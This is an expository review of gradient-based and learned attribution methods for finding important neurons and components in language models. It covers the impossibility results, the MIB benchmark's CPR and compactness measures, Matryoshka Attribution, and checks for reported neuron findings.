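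With many variables, the theorem also requires that when the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each variable, each variable's score depends only on its own function. IG and SHAP both satisfy this. The variable must also be able to vary continuously around its actual value, with the baseline at least partly outside the range the researcher is asking about. Finally, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line behaviour outside it, which ordinary neural networks can do. Under these conditions, for any two kinds of local behaviour and any score, there are two models that differ in that behaviour but give the variable that same score. A test based on the score alone therefore can't guarantee a true positive rate higher than its false positive rate.

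This is a worst-case result over all models in the class, and the methods may work better on the one trained network a researcher usually has. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this by training ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. They tested how well attributions predicted whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. IG and SHAP were close to chance in almost every case. On some of the tabular datasets, plain gradients and two other local methods did much better. On images, where each feature was a single pixel, no method clearly beat chance.

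IG may have predicted the direction of change poorly partly because of how the researchers read its scores. They took a high positive score to mean that raising the feature raises the output. But IG multiplies the average slope by the feature's value minus its baseline, which is negative when the feature lies below the baseline. For $f(x) = x$ at $x = -1$ with a zero baseline, the slope is +1 but the score is −1. Using each feature's lowest value as the baseline removes this problem, and IG generally did better with that baseline. Dividing each score by that difference would have been a fairer test.

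The theorem doesn't affect IG's original purpose, which is to divide up the difference between the output at the baseline and the output at the actual values. The plain gradient, by definition, describes how the output responds to sufficiently small changes. For larger changes, researchers can run the model with several different values. Suppose the output never changes faster than the variable does, and a researcher wants to know whether moving the variable by up to 0.05 can change the output by 0.01. By the formula of Bilodeau and colleagues, testing five randomly chosen values detects such a change 92% of the time without false alarms. For ten variables moving together, they estimate that a detection rate above 90% takes about 20,000 runs, because the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of variables.

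### Turning one neuron up and down

Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, took this direct approach with feed-forward neurons. They used nine language models, from BERT to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, and prompts that each model answered correctly. They picked neurons at random, shifted each one's activation in steps of 0.2 by up to 10 in either direction, and recorded the probability of the correct answer. They call the slope of the best-fit line through these points the neuron empirical gradient.

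They counted a neuron as linear if the correlation between the shift and the change in probability was at least 0.95 for shifts of up to 2. In the six models for which they report a figure, between 88% and 97% of the sampled neurons met this threshold.

A high correlation is a loose standard for linearity. If the output equalled the square of the activation, the correlation would be 0.97 for activations between 0 and 1, even though the slope would rise from 0 to 2. Random sampling also favours neurons that barely affect the output, and their small effects have little room to be nonlinear. In the Llama 2 models, a typical slope was about a millionth. The few neurons with high attribution scores may be less linear than average.

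Zhao and colleagues then compared these measured slopes with the gradients from backpropagation. The sizes agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.961. With the signs included, the average correlation was −0.429, and in the three BERT models it was about −0.9. They conclude that the gradient predicts how much a neuron matters but not in which direction. To correct this, they reverse the gradient's sign whenever the activation is negative.

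The sign reversal probably arises because the experiment counted any move away from zero as a positive shift. For a neuron at −0.1, that means lowering the activation, which would reverse the sign exactly as the correction assumes. The gradient can't be at fault, because if the output is nearly linear around the actual activation, the slope of that line and the derivative must have the same sign. With the correction, the correlation was above 0.99 in five of the six models and 0.81 in Llama2-7B. In BERT-base, the average error fell from 0.0061 to 0.000026. A reversed sign produces an error of twice the slope, so a typical slope was about 0.003, and the corrected gradient was accurate to roughly 1%.

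IG had a lower correlation with the measured slopes, between 0.54 and 0.86, but it estimates a contribution relative to zero, not a slope. When the researchers shifted the top-ranked neurons in Llama2-7B by up to 1, those ranked by the corrected gradient changed the answer's probability more than those ranked by IG, as expected of a ranking by slope. This doesn't show which ranking is better at finding neurons whose removal would damage the answer.

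Zhao and colleagues also shifted many random neurons at once, each in the direction that should make the answer more likely. The relation between the shift and the probability became less linear as they added neurons, but with 4,096 neurons the correlation was still at least 0.7 for shifts of up to 0.5. The individual effects therefore accumulate to some extent, but a correlation of 0.7 is weak evidence that they simply add up, because any curve that mostly rises will have a fairly high correlation.

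### Saturated attention, cancelling effects and noisy gradients

A neuron that acts through attention can have a large effect but almost no gradient. Suppose an attention head scores two tokens equally until a neuron adds 7 to the score for "Ireland". The softmax then gives "Ireland" 99.9% of the attention, and the slope of that attention with respect to the score is only 0.0009. Gradient times activation therefore predicts that removing the neuron would lower the attention by 0.64 percentage points. The attention would in fact fall from 99.9% to 50%, a drop nearly 80 times as large.

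AtP\* (2024), a revision of attribution patching, handles this by recomputing the attention weights exactly for changes to a head's queries and keys, the vectors from which the head computes its scores. Arora and colleagues, in *Matryoshka Attribution*, describe a later repair called GIM, whose developers consider saturated attention a major reason gradient methods fail. GIM does not change the forward pass, but it computes the softmax gradient as if all the scores were half as large. In the example, this raises the estimated fall from 0.006 to 0.10, which is still only a fifth of the true value.

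Cancelling effects cause a different error. Suppose a neuron raises the logit of "Dublin" by 2 directly and also activates a later neuron that lowers it by 1.9. The net effect is 0.1. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is off by 10%, the score could be as low as −0.09 or as high as 0.29, so the neuron's rank is close to arbitrary. AtP\* repeats the backward pass once for every layer, blocks the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute results. When it blocks the later neuron's layer, only the direct effect remains and the score is 2.

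Such an average measures how involved the neuron is, not the effect of removing it. Ablating the neuron alone changes the logit by only 0.1. The hidden effect of 2 appears only if the researcher also ablates the later neuron.

The third difficulty is that the gradients of deep models are noisy. Researchers can reduce the noise by taking more steps or by averaging over many prompts. Expected gradients, a variant of IG, uses only one random point on the path for each prompt and relies on having many prompts to even out the errors.

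### A common test for rankings

Researchers can compare these repairs using the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues published in 2025. It covers four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, and 12 combinations of model and task. The tasks include identifying which person in a sentence receives something, addition and subtraction, and multiple-choice science questions. Each prompt comes with a counterfactual prompt that has a different answer.

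After a method ranks the parts of the model, the benchmark keeps the highest-ranked parts as they are and replaces the activations of the others with those from the counterfactual prompt. It then measures faithfulness, the share of the logit difference that remains, for ten set sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the parts. The parts are attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks in the node-level version and the connections between them in the edge-level version, so neither version tests individual neurons.

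The main measure, CPR, is the area under the curve of faithfulness against set size. Besides the lack of an upper limit on faithfulness, Arora and colleagues point out that the area is computed on a linear scale even though the ten set sizes are spaced for a logarithmic one, so large sets dominate. Sets containing more than 20% of the parts supply 80% of the weight, while sets containing less than 1% of the parts supply under 1%. Even a random ordering of the parts scores about 0.25, because faithfulness has to rise to 1 once the set includes everything.

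They propose another measure, compactness, which tracks how often the correct answer has a higher logit than the counterfactual one and weights every doubling of the set size equally. Two invented rankings show how much the choice of measure matters.

| Ranking | Faithfulness up to 20% of parts | At 50% | At 100% | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1.45 | 0.17 |

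The compactness figures assume that the correct answer wins whenever faithfulness is at least 1 and never when it is 0. Ranking 1 identifies a tiny set that does everything the model does. Ranking 2 identifies nothing useful until it includes more than a fifth of the model, but CPR still scores Ranking 2 higher.

The next table gives average node-level results on the benchmark's validation data.

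| Method | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching, one gradient | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| RelP | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| IG, 5 steps | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| IG, 10 steps | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| IG, 30 steps | 1.29 | 0.46 |
| Expected gradients | 1.31 | 0.46 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 | 0.43 |
| GIM | 1.31 | 0.42 |
| Patching each part separately | 1.15 | 0.41 |

A single gradient is clearly inadequate here, and five steps of integrated gradients (IG) are too few. On one task, the ranking for Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 0.25 with five steps, no better than a random order, and 1.37 with ten. Going from 10 to 30 steps does not improve the ranking. Expected gradients does as well as 10-step IG with a tenth of the backward passes, so a researcher who wants a ranking for a whole dataset has little reason to run IG on every prompt.

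The scores in the table also suggest that counting products twice in attention did more harm than saturation in this test. RelP treats the attention weights as constants, and letting ordinary gradients through them raises its CPR only from 0.72 to 0.85. AttnLRP also lets gradients through, but halves them wherever attention multiplies two quantities, for the same reason that RelP halves them in gated layers. It scores 1.32. GIM adds the correction for saturation to similar rules and scores no higher.

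Arora and colleagues also ran AtP\* and report scores with and without its repairs on eight tasks. The repairs helped slightly on two, hurt slightly on one and made no difference on five. With them, the method needed up to 32,000 backward passes per task instead of up to 1,000. But the benchmark scores each attention head as a whole, without separate entries for queries and keys, so it can't show whether recomputing the attention weights works.

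The last row of the table is the most surprising. Patching each part separately measures its individual effect exactly, yet produces a worse ranking than 10-step IG. The opposite experiment, inserting one original activation into the counterfactual run, gives a CPR of 0.28, barely above that of a random order. Measuring each part's individual effect exactly is evidently not enough to find a set of parts that works together.

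### Learning the order

Arora and colleagues therefore search for good sets directly. Their method, Matryoshka Attribution, is named after Russian nesting dolls because each set it finds contains all the smaller ones. It learns one score for each unit as follows.

1. Give every unit a score of zero.
2. Pick a prompt, its counterfactual and a random set size $k$ between 1 and one less than the number of units.
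3. Convert the scores $s_i$ into weights $\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i + c)$ between 0 and 1, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and the constant $c$ makes the weights add up to $k$.
4. Run the model with each unit set to a blend: $\alpha_i$ times the activation it would have, plus $1-\alpha_i$ times its activation on the counterfactual prompt.
5. Backpropagate to the scores and change them so that the logit difference in favour of the original answer rises.
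6. Repeat from step 2, typically 500 times for heads and blocks and 5,000 times for neurons or connections.

For three units with scores of 2, 0 and −2, step 3 gives these weights:

| Unit | Score | Weight if $k=1$ | Weight if $k=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| B | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| C | −2 | 0.04 | 0.29 |

Every unit's weight rises with $k$, but the order of the units stays the same. Older mask-learning methods train a separate mask for each degree of sparsity, so they need far more compute to produce results for many set sizes.

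In its first step, the method is a form of IG. All scores are zero, so all weights are equal, and a random $k$ places every unit at the same random point $t$ between its counterfactual activation ($t=0$) and its original one ($t=1$). Let $D$ be the logit difference. With ordinary gradient descent, a unit's expected score after one step is proportional to

$$\int_0^1 6t(1-t)\,\frac{\partial D}{\partial \alpha_i}\,dt$$

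minus the average of this quantity over all units. The factor $6t(1-t)$ gives the middle of the path the most weight, whereas ordinary IG weights all points equally. Subtracting the average doesn't affect the ranking. The proof doesn't cover Adam, the optimiser used for the main results, which rescales every update. With Adam's usual settings, the first step depends only on the sign of each gradient after subtracting the average.

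Later steps differ from IG because the weights are no longer equal. The method now measures each unit's gradient while the highly ranked units are mostly on and the others mostly off. Suppose the output is $\min(1, a+b) + 0.6c$, with $a = 1$, $b = 0.9$, $c = 1$ and zero baselines. IG gives $a$, $b$ and $c$ scores of 0.53, 0.47 and 0.6. Ablating them separately lowers the output by 0.1, 0 and 0.6. IG and ablation both rank $c$ first, but the best single unit to keep is $a$, because keeping only $a$ gives an output of 1, while keeping only $c$ gives 0.6. Optimising the output at every set size therefore favours ranking $a$ first, but whether training finds the best order has to be tested.

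The impossibility theorem doesn't apply to these scores because their sum is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every score leaves all the weights unchanged. This also means that a score doesn't measure how much of the output a unit accounts for. The scores are trained only to identify which units to keep, so they don't show whether a small increase in a unit's activation would help. The published version also learns one ranking per dataset, so it can't explain an individual answer.

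### Neurons and the two measures

When *Matryoshka Attribution* appeared in September 2026, its edge-level version ranked first on MIB's official leaderboard, which uses a secret test set, with an average score of 5.6 to the runner-up's 1.95. At node level, its CPR on the validation data was 2.06, much higher than that of any method in the table above, but its compactness was 0.48, almost the same as 10-step IG's.

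At edge level, the method had a higher CPR than 10-step IG on the validation data (6.59 against 1.61) but a lower average compactness (0.83 against 0.94). Its large lead on the leaderboard therefore doesn't mean that it is better at finding small sets of connections.

Arora and colleagues extended the benchmark to individual feed-forward neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and ranked each neuron separately at each token position. The table shows their results, averaged over four subject-verb agreement tasks and four arithmetic tasks.

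| Method | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Attribution patching, one gradient | 1.49 | 0.48 |
| IG, 10 steps | 1.47 | 0.60 |
| AttnLRP | 1.63 | 0.54 |
| Older mask learning (DBM, one mask) | 4.76 | 0.25 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 6.22 | 0.56 |
| Matryoshka Attribution, small sets drawn more often | 3.90 | 0.62 |

A CPR of 6.22 means that the selected neurons produce, on average across set sizes, about six times the intact model's logit difference. The method achieves this partly by identifying neurons that lower the logit difference and ranking them last. Identifying those neurons is useful, but a set that produces six times the model's logit difference doesn't accurately represent the model's behavior.

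Compactness matters more than CPR to someone who wants a short list of neurons, and IG scores slightly better on it than the standard version of the new method. If small sets are drawn more often in step 2, the new method scores 0.02 higher than IG. The gradient methods also differ more in compactness than in CPR. Using one gradient is nearly as good as IG on the verb tasks (compactness of 0.59 to 0.63, against 0.66 to 0.69 for IG) but much worse on arithmetic (0.27 to 0.38, against 0.49 to 0.55).

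The neuron results also required more tuning. With Adam's usual settings, the method did worse on neurons than plain gradient descent, and Arora and colleagues had to change one setting by a factor of a million. The results for heads and blocks were mostly stable across training runs with different random seeds, except on the harder set of science questions in Llama, where the CPR was 2.99 in the main run but averaged 2.50 over three runs.

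At node level, the weaker gradient methods rank attention heads much as Matryoshka Attribution does, but they rank feed-forward blocks differently. Expected gradients, AttnLRP, separate patching and the older mask-learning methods agree more closely with Matryoshka Attribution on both heads and blocks. Most studies of facts have searched for neurons in feed-forward blocks, so gradient rankings that take little compute are least dependable where researchers have relied on such rankings most. However, the comparison covers only whole blocks, and a method could rank the neurons inside a block correctly even if it ranks the block itself incorrectly.

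### Checks for a reported neuron

Suppose a paper uses a gradient method to find 20 neurons for "Dublin" and shows that ablating them lowers the probability of the answer.

A reader should first check whether the study has a random control, and then how the researchers chose its neurons. For a useful control, they would sample neurons from the same layers as the selected neurons, with similar activations, and repeat the sampling several times to show how much the result varies. If the researchers tuned a threshold until the ablation worked, they should have tuned the control in the same way.

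The test prompts should differ from those used to select the neurons. They should include new wordings of the original question, as well as questions about related facts, such as Ireland's currency and France's capital. A secret test set, like the one behind MIB's leaderboard, also prevents researchers from tuning a method to the test.

The researchers should also have ablated the neurons together, preferably in sets of several sizes. If 10 neurons have hardly any effect, 20 have a moderate one and 40 have a large one, then 20 is just where the researchers stopped. A separate test, keeping the 20 and replacing everything else, shows whether they are enough to produce the answer.

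Finally, a second method that makes different approximations should find many of the same neurons. Agreement between IG and expected gradients is weak evidence because both estimate nearly the same quantity, so patching or a learned mask is a better check. If the second method returns a different list, researchers can ablate each list separately and then both together. If the model still produces "Dublin" without either list but fails without both, it has two ways to reach that answer, and the original 20 neurons are only one of them.
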